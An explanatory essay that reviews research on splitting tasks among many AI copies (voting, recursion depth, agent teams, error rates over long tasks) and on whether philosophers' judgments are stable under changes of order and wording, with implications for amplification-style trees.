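In 2018, Christiano and colleagues ran an early experiment on five puzzles. In one puzzle, a list sends each number from 1 to 64 to another number, and the model has to say where you end up if you start at, say, 5 and follow the list 64 times. You can split this by asking where the first 32 steps lead, and then where another 32 lead from there. After five more halvings, each question is a single look-up.

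The untrained model's random answers did no lasting harm, because it learned the easiest questions first and then used its answers to those to learn harder ones. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, while ordinary training took tens of millions of worked answers. But each question had one right answer, and a hand-written program always split the questions correctly.

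In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried a messier task, summarising books. A version of GPT-3 summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, until it had one summary of the whole book. About 5 per cent of the results were as good as human-written summaries. Some mistakes came from splitting up the text. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model had only the passage, so it wrote that he wanted to marry her. The copy that combines the summaries doesn't see the chapter, so it has little chance of catching this mistake.

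*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) sorts such failures into three kinds. The pieces may depend on one another, as they did in the novel. The model may get confused by reading too much at once. Or it may combine the partial answers badly. Splitting a text reduces the confusion but makes the other two problems possible. If the text is long enough, a weaker model that reads it in pieces can beat a stronger one that reads it all at once.

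### A million moves without a mistake

The most striking success so far is on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, and language models that write out the whole solution usually fail beyond five or six discs. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to solve the puzzle with 20 discs, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

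Each call to the model made one move. The model received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the positions of the discs, and returned the next move and the new positions, which went to the next call. This is a relay, like the one Goldhaber ran for Ought, but each call's output is only a few lines long and contains everything the next call needs from it.

The calls also voted. The model answered each question repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. Three matching answers settled the matter at once, but if the first three split two to one, the leading answer needed at least two more votes. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. With a required lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

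1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ].

If the model is wrong once in 1,000 moves and k is 3, the wrong answer wins about one vote in a billion. Over a million moves, every vote will very probably pick the right answer, while a single copy would make about 1,000 mistakes.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Every call included a strategy that works for any even number of discs, so the model did not have to work out how to solve the puzzle. Each position has one right answer under that strategy, so a computer can count matching answers. The mistakes were also mostly independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it never got the same step wrong both times.

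Even so, a few steps were much harder for the model, for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues got better results on these steps by discarding any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, without checking whether the move was right. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens (words or parts of words) was wrong, compared with about one in 1,000 shorter answers. When a program repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps. A parent in the tree could similarly reject a rambling reply without knowing the right answer.

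The voting was affordable because each call handled only a small piece of the task. If each call had to make 10,000 moves, it would hardly ever get them all right, and two calls with mistakes would hardly ever give the same answer. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, solving the puzzle this way would cost more than 10,000 times as much as solving it in small pieces.

They also tried having the model do the splitting, with some calls proposing ways to divide a problem in two and others voting on the proposals. They describe the early results, on multiplying large numbers, as promising, but leave open whether some important problems can't be split into steps a model can do, or can be split only in ways that nobody can find. Yudkowsky and Wentworth had the same doubt about dividing problems among people.

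### Copies that read earlier mistakes

In Meyerson and colleagues' relay, no call included the history of the game. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a reason this might matter. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It didn't have to plan or know anything beyond the list.

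All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs when it had to answer without reasoning first. The models also became less accurate on each turn as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with answers they had prepared, some of them wrong. The more mistakes this record contained, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. Very large models did well after a long record if it was correct, but they still did worse if it contained mistakes.

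Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. For models that answer directly, deleting the earlier turns helped, but telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

A tree automatically discards most of the record of its work. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), a copy that takes on a subproblem sees only its own stretch of text, and its parent gets back only the answer. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) warns that wrong subanswers can still ruin the final one as trees get deeper, but argues that discarding the working keeps mistakes in it from affecting other copies. However, the parent can then no longer look at the working to find out where a suspicious answer came from.

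### Adding more levels

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, tested how much extra levels help. They kept a long text outside the model and at first gave the model little more than the text's length and opening. The model could write programs that searched the text, cut it up and sent the pieces to other models. This setup resembles Ought's proposed pointers, which let a worker pass on a document without reading it.

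At depth 0, the model could write programs but couldn't call other models. At depth 1, it could call models that answered directly. At depths 2 and 3, the models it called could make calls too. The table gives scores out of 100. "Alone" means the model received the whole text in the usual way.

| Model | Task | Alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Answer questions about a program's code | 24 | 58 | 62 | 66 | 58 |
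| GPT-5 | Answer questions from 1,000 documents | 0 | 88 | 91.3 | 92 | 92 |
| GPT-5 | Classify and count entries in a list | 44 | 36 | 56 | 56.5 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | Find matching pairs of entries | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58 | 65.5 | 76 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Answer questions about a program's code | 20 | 66 | 56 | 54 | 44 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Answer questions from 1,000 documents | 0 | 46 | 44.7 | 68 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Classify and count entries in a list | 36 | 43.5 | 48 | 26 | 32 |
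| Qwen3-Coder | Find matching pairs of entries | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19 | 21.1 |

With GPT-5 at the top and the smaller GPT-5-mini below it, the average score rises from about 56 at depth 0 to 71 at depth 3. Most of the gain after depth 1 comes from the task of finding pairs, which had only 20 questions. Qwen3-Coder's average falls slightly, from about 43 to 41, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to mistakes in the programs it writes. Every copy that can make calls has to write a program, so each extra level adds more programs that can fail. Adding levels can therefore help a model that makes few mistakes and harm one that makes more, as we would expect from the calculations about error rates.

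*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the method with other models and found that accuracy dropped with deeper calls. In one test, a model had to find an item hidden in a long text. At depth 2, some copies stopped searching and returned well-known mathematical and physical constants from memory. In another test, DeepSeek v3.2 spent more than 12 minutes on one question because it kept launching new calls to check answers it already had. A human parent who distrusts every answer can likewise waste her hour on rechecking.

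The way a model splits the task may matter more than the number of levels. Zhang and colleagues also tried a set of difficult reasoning problems with many connected parts. GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7 per cent. With programs and one level of calls it solved 50.6 per cent, and with hints from the researchers on how to split the problems it solved 65.6 per cent. Without hints, the score rose overall but fell sharply in some subjects. In maths it fell from 26 to 5.6 per cent, though with hints it reached 32. In chess it rose from 36.6 to 93 per cent without hints. This fits Saunders's view that a tree depends heavily on whoever writes its manual. Wentworth could also point out that people had to supply the hints on splitting the problems, which is the part he considers hard.

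Deep trees still have a theoretical advantage. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* proves that recursion to a fixed depth gives a model no more computing power than working in a single context, while unlimited depth gives it exponentially more. This result concerns what models could compute in principle, not how accurate they would be.

### Teams that share a budget

Wentworth and Dai disagreed about whether copies with the same goal would still waste effort on coordination. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single AI agent (a model that can take a series of actions, such as searching the web) with four kinds of team. They tested up to nine models on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations, and gave every system the same total reasoning budget.

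| Arrangement | How it works | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One model does everything | 46.6% |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and another puts their reports together without comparing them | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | Agents discuss the task with one another | 47.7% |
| Centralised | A coordinator assigns the work and checks it | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | A coordinator assigns the work, and agents can also talk to one another | 45.2% |

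Results differed much more between tasks than these averages show. On questions about company finances, the centralised team got 63.1 per cent right, while a single agent got 34.9 per cent. One agent could read official filings while another read the news and a third studied the business. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, a single agent scored 56.8 per cent, the centralised team 28.2 and the independent team 17. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and made the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the making to different agents, though only the making was a substantial task.

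Kim, Gu and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised ones. These figures measure how much extra work coordination failures caused, as estimated from records of the agents' activity, not how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Independent teams failed on 63 per cent of tasks and single agents on 53.4 per cent, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often. When Kim, Gu and colleagues tried to predict success from several measures at once, their measure of error growth had no clear effect of its own.

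Teams whose agents checked one another's work made about 23 per cent fewer factual errors than a single agent. Coordinators were especially good at catching omissions, where an agent ignores something the team has already established. These occurred in 24.1 per cent of cases in independent teams and 8.3 per cent in centralised ones. In the car example, a coordinator might have noticed that nobody had taken the model's rust into account, but only if it knew which model the family owned.

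Communication overhead also grew quickly with team size. In Kim, Gu and colleagues' data, a single agent took about seven turns of reasoning, and their fitted trend predicts about 157 for a team of ten. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern when agents built software together. Each agent used the least text in teams of about eight, and both the amount per agent and the total rose in larger teams. These results support Wentworth's point that coordination is hard even without office politics. But Dai's argument was about a tree with free labour, whereas in a team with a fixed budget every message takes time away from the task.

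Kim, Gu and colleagues also suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. The effect behind this threshold was no longer statistically significant when they accounted for having only six sets of tasks, so it is probably best to treat the threshold as a rough pattern.

### Does the error rate stay constant?

In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

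Sinha and colleagues derive the same rule for steps. If each step is right with probability p, and the model never corrects a mistake, the longest task it completes with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. The ratio of the 80 per cent length to the 50 per cent length is therefore

ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32,

whatever p is. A model should be able to complete 80 per cent of tasks that are about a third as long as those it completes half the time.

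METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, calls these lengths time horizons and measures them by how long skilled people take to do the tasks. On METR's original suite of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Ord's rule predicts an 80 per cent horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes, about a tenth of the 50 per cent horizon.

If a model failed at a constant rate per minute, an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes would imply a 50 per cent horizon of only about 84 minutes. Claude did much better on long tasks than its failures on short ones would suggest. One possible reason is that it can't do some tasks at all, however short they are. If it always failed on 16 per cent of tasks, and failed at a constant rate per minute on the rest, its 80 per cent horizon would be about 9 per cent of its 50 per cent horizon, very close to what METR measured.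 The model might also notice and fix some of its mistakes on long tasks, which would lower its chance of failing in any given minute.

If copies can repair their mistakes, the tree is more likely to complete long tasks than the formula implies. If every copy fails on the same 16 per cent of tasks, voting won't help with those tasks, just as it doesn't help with Hugh's blind spots. We can't tell from METR's two numbers which explanation is right, or whether both are partly right.

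The numbers are also uncertain. METR estimates both horizons by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. Its range for Claude's 50 per cent horizon was 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. If the true value were near the bottom, the 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes would be about a quarter of it, much closer to Ord's prediction, though the 80 per cent figure might change too. Longer tasks may also differ from shorter ones in more than length. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, where every step was the same kind of addition, the error rate rose as the task went on. A rising error rate would make the 80 per cent horizon more than a third of the 50 per cent one. A constant rate is still a useful first guess, but Claude's results and Sinha's depart from it in opposite directions.

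### Work that something can check

A tree can choose among answers much more reliably if a computer can check them. For example, mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker then checks whether every step follows from the ones before. If a model finds a valid proof only one time in 20 and its attempts are independent, 100 attempts will include at least one valid proof more than 99 per cent of the time, and the checker will identify it. A vote might still choose a wrong answer, because the right one wins only if it is more common than each of the wrong ones.

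The checker also lets copies divide the work without trusting one another, because one copy can prove a small result and another can use it without reading the proof. Shared errors do less harm, because if all the copies make the same mistake, the tree fails to find a proof but doesn't accept a false one. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what people intended, since a copy can correctly prove the wrong statement, just as node A in the car example did its sum correctly for the wrong car.

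Most research has no such checker for its main conclusions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

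Code gives an agent feedback because a program that crashes has clearly gone wrong, but an experiment can run perfectly and still fail to answer the question. Kim, Gu and colleagues' finance questions fall between the two. Checking reduced factual errors most on those questions, by 31.4 per cent, which Kim, Gu and colleagues attribute to numerical answers being easier to verify. Two research projects are a very small sample, and authors who have already studied a question may prefer their own approach. The agents also weren't organised as a deep tree with thousands of copies, but more copies would have helped only if some of them could tell which results the authors would reject, and why.

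### From models to people

The success on the Towers of Hanoi carries over to people better than some of the other findings. It depended on a low error rate, mostly independent mistakes and answers that could match exactly, not on the workers being language models. If people made mistakes as rarely and as independently, the same vote would correct theirs. The result is good evidence that a long chain of fallible workers can get the right answer, but only for tasks that someone already knows how to split.

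The failures are harder to interpret. A careful person would probably not write a program that won't run, as a copy of Qwen3-Coder did, or answer a search with a physical constant, as another model did. All these models date from 2025 or 2026, and newer ones may also avoid such mistakes. So we can infer little about where extra levels would stop helping Hugh from where they stopped helping Qwen3-Coder. Sinha and colleagues contrast their models with people, who usually get better at a task with practice. Hugh's copies would lose some of that advantage, because each starts fresh and has only an hour.

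Splitting a task also helps models because they can take in only a limited amount of text at once, which matters less for a person working alone. GPT-5 scored zero on questions about 1,000 documents because the documents exceeded this limit, so almost any method of dividing them would have helped. A person with a month could read many of the documents and take notes, but a person with only an hour, like those in the tree, couldn't. The result is therefore more relevant to the people in the tree than to the unhurried thinker whose conclusions the tree is supposed to match.

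These experiments are most useful for studying how to organise the tree, because researchers can change how much each copy sees, who checks its work or who splits the question while keeping everything else the same. Ought couldn't do this with volunteers, nor could Wentworth with start-ups. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, hints about how to split maths problems raised the score from 5.6 to 32 per cent with the same model and the same number of levels. People might need such hints less often, but that would need testing on people.

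## How well people reason about philosophy, and whether reflection ends in one place

Dai doubts that people have a reliable way to get philosophical answers right. Philosophy has no answer key, but experimenters can test whether people's answers change for reasons that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two questions. Several experimenters have tested professional philosophers this way, using cases that many of the philosophers know well.

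### The runaway boxcar

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman ran the best-known tests. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they gave pairs of moral cases to philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. In one case, Switch, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and you can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one person. In the other, Push, you can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into its path.

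People who see Push first tend to call it bad and then judge Switch about as bad, while people who see Switch first tend to accept it but reject Push. The table shows the share of people who rated the two cases equally good or bad.

| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| People outside universities | 53% | 68% |
| Other academics | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |

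Training in philosophy, or even in ethics, didn't make people's judgments any more stable.

The order also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect, which would explain why Push is worse than Switch. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Schwitzgebel reports that 62 per cent of philosophers who saw Switch first accepted the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases favoured the same answer, the figures were 70 and 28 per cent. He suggested that in such cases philosophers use their skill mainly to find principles that justify verdicts they reach in the same way as everyone else. If a node passes up only the principle, its parent can't tell that the verdict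 depended on which case came first.

Their second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), gave people a better chance to resist bias. It had 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half were told to think about arguments on both sides and about other ways to describe each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

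The study also used a well-known problem about a disease that will kill 800 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. A second version describes the same options by how many people will die. Across this problem and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble when they read about lives saved, and 79 per cent when they read about deaths. The figures for the other academics were 43 and 83 per cent.

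Telling people to reflect roughly doubled the time they took, but the effects of order and wording were no smaller. Nor were they smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems or said they already had a stable opinion. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found this surprising and still suspected that some people are expert enough to resist these effects. They also couldn't reproduce the earlier effect on principles. This time 59 per cent of philosophers accepted double effect after seeing Switch first and 62 per cent after seeing it second, though few of them had taken the test under conditions close to the original.

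The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people may be responding sensibly to the wording, because "200 people will be saved" could mean "at least 200". If so, the wording should matter just as much when the problem comes second, but people who had just answered a similar problem with the opposite wording were closer to an even split.

These results count against a tree that relies on quick judgments. Suppose 25 philosophers, picked at random, vote on the disease problem. Using the study's percentages, a majority would choose the gamble more than 99 per cent of the time if the parent asked about deaths, and about 3 per cent of the time if she asked about lives saved. She could detect the conflict by asking both ways, but she would still have to decide which answer to believe. The results are weaker evidence about slow judgments, because people in the reflection group typically spent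 98 seconds on the first boxcar case, while a node has an hour.

### Signs of expertise

Other studies have found some differences between philosophers and laypeople. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested both groups for five kinds of bias. In one case, a shark is swimming towards five people. Carl can draw it away by making a noise, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Some participants read that the noise would result in the five being saved, and others that it would result in the fisherman being killed. The wording clearly affected laypeople but had no clear effect on moral philosophers.

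The philosophers did fall for the disease problem, and over all five cases the difference between the groups could have been chance. When Schwitzgebel asked whether the results were corrected for testing several biases at once, Wiegmann replied that the shark result would no longer be statistically significant after correction, though he would still bet on it. Horvath and Wiegmann think that even if the result holds up, nobody can tell without experiments which biases philosophers resist. A team writing a manual for the nodes would therefore have to test the nodes for each bias separately.

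Philosophers and laypeople may also differ because philosophers have learned the standard answers. A study described in Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* (2023) concluded that philosophers probably have no special skill at judging thought experiments. Students often have to know the accepted verdict for a course and may just adopt it. Copies of a philosopher might then agree on a textbook verdict that none of them had worked out.

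Someone can be easily swayed and still be a good judge overall. Chess masters who have just seen an unrelated problem often abandon the right solution to the one in front of them, but they still understand chess far better than beginners. The philosopher Theodore Bach uses this example to separate stability from accuracy. He then considers a more worrying argument, that philosophers have had no chance to become accurate.

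Critics compare philosophy with other professions. Weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess players quickly learn whether they were right, and they do better than novices. Clinical psychiatrists, long-range political forecasters and financial advisers get much poorer feedback, and they generally don't. A nurse who expects a patient to have a heart attack soon finds out whether the prediction was right, but philosophers never get that kind of feedback on their views about what morality requires. The critics conclude that philosophers' intuitions are probably no better than novices'.

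Bach, in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status*, gives three reasons why these findings may not carry over:

- **The tasks are different.** The research mostly covers predicting events, choosing interventions and sorting things into fixed categories. Someone who asks what knowledge is wants a general explanation and isn't predicting anything.
- **The experts often lost to a formula.** Pennsylvania's parole board predicted reoffending less well than a formula with three variables: past convictions, type of offence and breaches of prison rules. But a person had to work out which variables mattered. Professional stock pickers have also lost to formulas while still beating novices.
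- **People can improve at some tasks without direct feedback.** Bach thinks philosophical theorising resembles these tasks more than it resembles forecasting.

*In Defence of Armchair Expertise* (Bach 2019) suggests that philosophers learn by noticing whether a theory is simple and whether it unifies things that had seemed separate. A tree could also use this kind of feedback, because getting it doesn't require a laboratory.

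Bach's reply weakens the comparison with stock pickers, but it doesn't show that philosophers' theories are accurate. He also allows that the critics' argument may be strongest in areas such as applied ethics, where philosophers recommend actions. The foundation faces this kind of question when it must choose between saving 1,000 people for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 10¹⁸. "Always go by the average" does well by Bach's measures because it is very simple and covers every case. But if the foundation follows it, it must let the 1,000 people die. The rule's simplicity doesn't settle whether the people in the tree should accept that verdict or treat it as a reason to reject the rule.

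### Do philosophers come to agree?

If experts were getting closer to the truth, we would expect them to agree more over time. David Bourget and David Chalmers put 100 questions to professional philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, and 1,785 replied. One question was about Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one holding a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Taking both gets you a thousand dollars more whatever is in the closed box, but people who take only the closed box usually end up much richer.

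| Question | Answers that philosophers accepted or leaned towards |
|---|---|
| Is there an external world that we can know about? | Yes, about 80% |
| Should you push the man to save five? | No, 56%; yes, 22% |
| One box or two in Newcomb's problem? | Two, 39%; one, 31% |
| Which general theory of ethics is right? | Virtue ethics, 37%; deontology, 32%; consequentialism, 31% |

The remaining respondents were undecided or gave some other answer, and all respondents could choose more than one answer. Virtue ethics starts from good character, deontology from duties and rights, and consequentialism from the results of actions. If exactly one of these theories is right, more than 60 per cent of the philosophers don't hold it. A random philosopher at a node would then probably give the wrong answer when asked which theory is right, and having more philosophers vote wouldn't correct the error.

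In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015), Chalmers argued that philosophers haven't converged much on answers to the big questions, so they can't have converged much on the truth. Mathematicians, by comparison, have at least partly solved most of the 23 problems that David Hilbert set out in 1900. Chalmers granted that philosophy makes other kinds of progress. One reason he gave for the lack of convergence is that philosophical arguments rarely force anyone to agree, because an opponent can always deny a premise.

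Philosophers who consider the chain of 2,750 swaps, for example, may each reject a different claim. They then understand one another's positions much better, including what each has had to give up. A tree could probably list what each position gives up faster than any university department could, and the foundation would find that useful, but the list wouldn't be enough to settle the decision.

Daniel Stoljar is more hopeful. In *Philosophical Progress* (2017), he argues that philosophers have solved many old problems and that people overlook this because similar problems have taken their place. Descartes, for instance, believed that the mind isn't physical partly because he thought no machine could reply sensibly to whatever people said to it. Few philosophers would argue that way now, but philosophers still disagree about why physical processes give rise to experience. Similarly, Gettier's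 counterexamples persuaded most philosophers that a justified true belief isn't always knowledge, and philosophers then argued about what else knowledge needs.

János Tőzsér takes the opposite view in *The Failure of Philosophical Knowledge* (2023). He argues that philosophers have never produced a compelling case for any of their substantive theories, and so aren't entitled to believe them. One objection is that his own claim is philosophical and many philosophers reject it, so by his standard he may not be entitled to believe it either.

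Stoljar seems right about the history, but his kind of progress takes time to become useful. A foundation that has to spend its money this year gains little from learning that its question has turned into a better one. Over a longer period, the tree could help by ruling out bad answers, provided people didn't mistake the remaining answers for settled knowledge.

### When the order of arguments decides the answer

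The survey compares different people, while a tree of copies depends on how one person reflects. Suppose Hugh hears three claims about the foundation's choice:

1. Each small swap, from a safer option to a slightly riskier one that would save twice as many people, is an improvement.
2. If every swap is an improvement, the whole series is too.
3. It is wrong to let 1,000 people die for a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving others.

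Hugh can consistently accept any two of these claims, but not all three. If he considers them one at a time and accepts each one that fits what he already believes, he will reject whichever comes last. Each of the three possible final views results from two of the six possible orders. All three views are stable, because the two claims he accepted give him an argument against the third.

He could wait until he had heard all three and then drop the one he trusted least. The order would then matter only if it affected how much he trusted each claim. The 2015 study suggests that it might. Participants rated Switch on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), and their average rating was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second.

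The tree has an unusual advantage in testing whether the order of arguments affects people's conclusions, because every copy of Hugh starts without having heard them. Schwitzgebel said he wished for an endless supply of philosophers who knew nothing of his hypotheses, since each can take such a test only once without knowing what is coming. Ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 orders. A tree of 1.1 billion people could give each order to a different copy, though a few thousand orders picked at random would probably be enough. If nearly all the copies reached the same view, Hugh could be fairly sure that the order of those ten arguments hadn't decided it. If they split, the tree shouldn't report a single answer with confidence.

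Someone still has to choose the ten arguments, and that choice may depend on the history of the subject. The philosopher Mike Otsuka gave an example in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post. In one variant of the boxcar problem, the side track loops back, so the five survive only because the boxcar hits the one person. Most moral philosophers think it is permissible to divert the boxcar in this case, but they first met it as a variant of the ordinary side-track case. Otsuka instead showed his students a case like Push, followed by a looping version of it. Most of those who gave an opinion thought that killing the one person was wrong in both. He wondered whether philosophers would hold a different view if a case like his had come first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had looked in published papers for a link between the order of the cases and the author's conclusions, but found no strong one.

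Another reader suggested telling philosophers about order effects and letting them reconsider. Schwitzgebel thought this could reduce the effects, but might also strengthen them by making people try harder to be consistent. He added that even if their answers became stable, they might still be wrong.

Different people may end up further apart. Most philosophers in the survey had thought about such questions for years, and they still disagreed. Some of this disagreement may come from poor reasoning. Byrd reports that philosophers who make more reasoning errors tend towards certain views. If such errors cause the disagreement, more careful thought should reduce it. But the views might also be causing the errors.

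A finding by Joshua Knobe and Ivar Hannikainen suggests another explanation. According to a talk abstract posted by Bauer (2026), they used people's own reports and mouse movements to look for conflicting intuitions about fifteen thought experiments. People often felt drawn to an answer they went on to reject, and felt more strongly drawn to it when more people gave that answer. People who disagree may therefore share the same intuitions but weigh them differently. Sharing intuitions would help them understand one another but wouldn't make them agree, because two people could reason perfectly and still weigh the intuitions differently.

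### What a split would mean

How much this matters depends on what makes a philosophical answer right. Suppose there are philosophical facts, just as there are facts about the weight of Mars. If Hugh's answer changes with the order in which he considers things, at least some of his answers are wrong, but the tree can't tell which. If he reaches the same answer in every order, that is encouraging, but he may have a bias that affects every order equally. Agreement between people who started from very different views would be stronger evidence, though they could share a bias too.

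Suppose there are no such facts, and the right answer for Hugh is whatever he would conclude after ideal reflection. Other people may then reach different answers without anyone being mistaken. But if Hugh's conclusion depends on the order in which he considers the arguments, it isn't clear which conclusion counts as his.

In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith considers the view that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of them would care about, one who was better informed and had thought more clearly. He points out that there are many ways to idealise a person. Hugh could think alone for a million years, talk everything over with friends, or have his mind enlarged until he hardly resembled himself. These versions might want different things, and some might want things that seem monstrous to him now. Hugh could choose the version he trusts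 most, but he would be choosing with his present values, which idealisation was supposed to improve. If he left the choice to an idealised Hugh, he would first have to choose which idealised Hugh to ask.

HCH is also a way to idealise someone. A tree whose members have an hour each might reach different conclusions from one whose members have a day, and Hugh's values may not determine which tree's conclusions count as his. Carlsmith thinks a person can still learn a great deal from what their idealised selves would say, as they would from advisers. But he thinks people may sometimes have to decide for themselves what to value, because no fact about an ideal self determines the answer.

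Some questions may also be indeterminate, with no single right answer even for one person. "How many grains of sand make a heap?" is probably one. One could then treat a claim as settled if every reasonable way of reflecting leads to it, and as open if only some do. In the example of the three claims, four of the six orders lead Hugh to refuse the long shot. If the question is indeterminate, that majority means nothing, because it depends on how many orders happen to leave out each claim. The tree should report the split and leave the choice to the foundation.

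The people at the nodes would also have to know which of these situations they were in, and philosophers disagree about that. In the survey, 62 per cent leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, and 26 per cent leaned against it. To be cautious, the people at the nodes could report how the tree's answer varies with the order of the arguments, the wording and the time allowed, which would be useful on any of the three views.

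### Testing models without an answer key

In his interview with Forethought, Dai also discussed whether AI systems' philosophical and strategic competence will inevitably lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, maths and science. Answering that question requires measuring their philosophical and strategic competence.

In 2024, Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues tested models with questions about situations like Newcomb's problem. Some questions had right answers, because they tested whether a model understood what a given theory recommends. Others asked which theory the model preferred, on which experts disagree. Models that did better on the first kind tended to be more sympathetic to evidential decision theory, which usually favours taking one box. This might mean that better reasoners converge on that theory, or the models might have picked up the preference from similar training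 data. Philosophers lean slightly towards taking both boxes.

*MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2025) grades models' moral reasoning instead of their verdicts. It has 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria from experts, such as points a good answer should mention or avoid. Models' scores on maths, coding and science tests didn't predict how well they did on this one, which fits Dai's worry. Developers could also train models on the criteria, but a model might then learn to mention what experts mention, as students learn the accepted verdict on a thought experiment.

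Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested language models for the kind of instability that Schwitzgebel and Cushman had found in people. Most were biased towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so their advice could reverse when the question asked whether to do nothing rather than whether to act. They also favoured inaction more strongly than people did. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

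Such tests are easy to run on copies, but a model that always gave the same answer would pass them all. A good reasoner should also change its mind when it has a reason to. To test this, one could take arguments that experts consider sound and plant a mistake in half of them, such as a word that changes its meaning partway through. A model should be persuaded more often by the sound arguments than by the flawed ones, whichever conclusion they support. The experimenter knows where the mistakes are, so nobody needs to know whether the conclusions are true. But this test covers only mistakes that people already know how to plant.

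Testing would be easier on some views of philosophy. Followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein think its purpose is to clear up confusions in how people use words, and language models are already good at criticising and clarifying writing. People could at least say whether a model had helped them see a problem more clearly, though they might feel less confused when they aren't.

A harder test would be whether a model can make a discovery that philosophers later accepted. Someone could train a model only on texts from before 1963, when Gettier published his counterexamples, and ask it whether knowledge is justified true belief. Counterexamples like Gettier's would be good evidence that the model can find a flaw almost everyone had missed. Repeating Bertrand Russell's stopped clock example wouldn't count, because he published it in 1948. There would be few such tests, because philosophers have agreed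 on few discoveries. Most of those discoveries refute a theory without establishing another.
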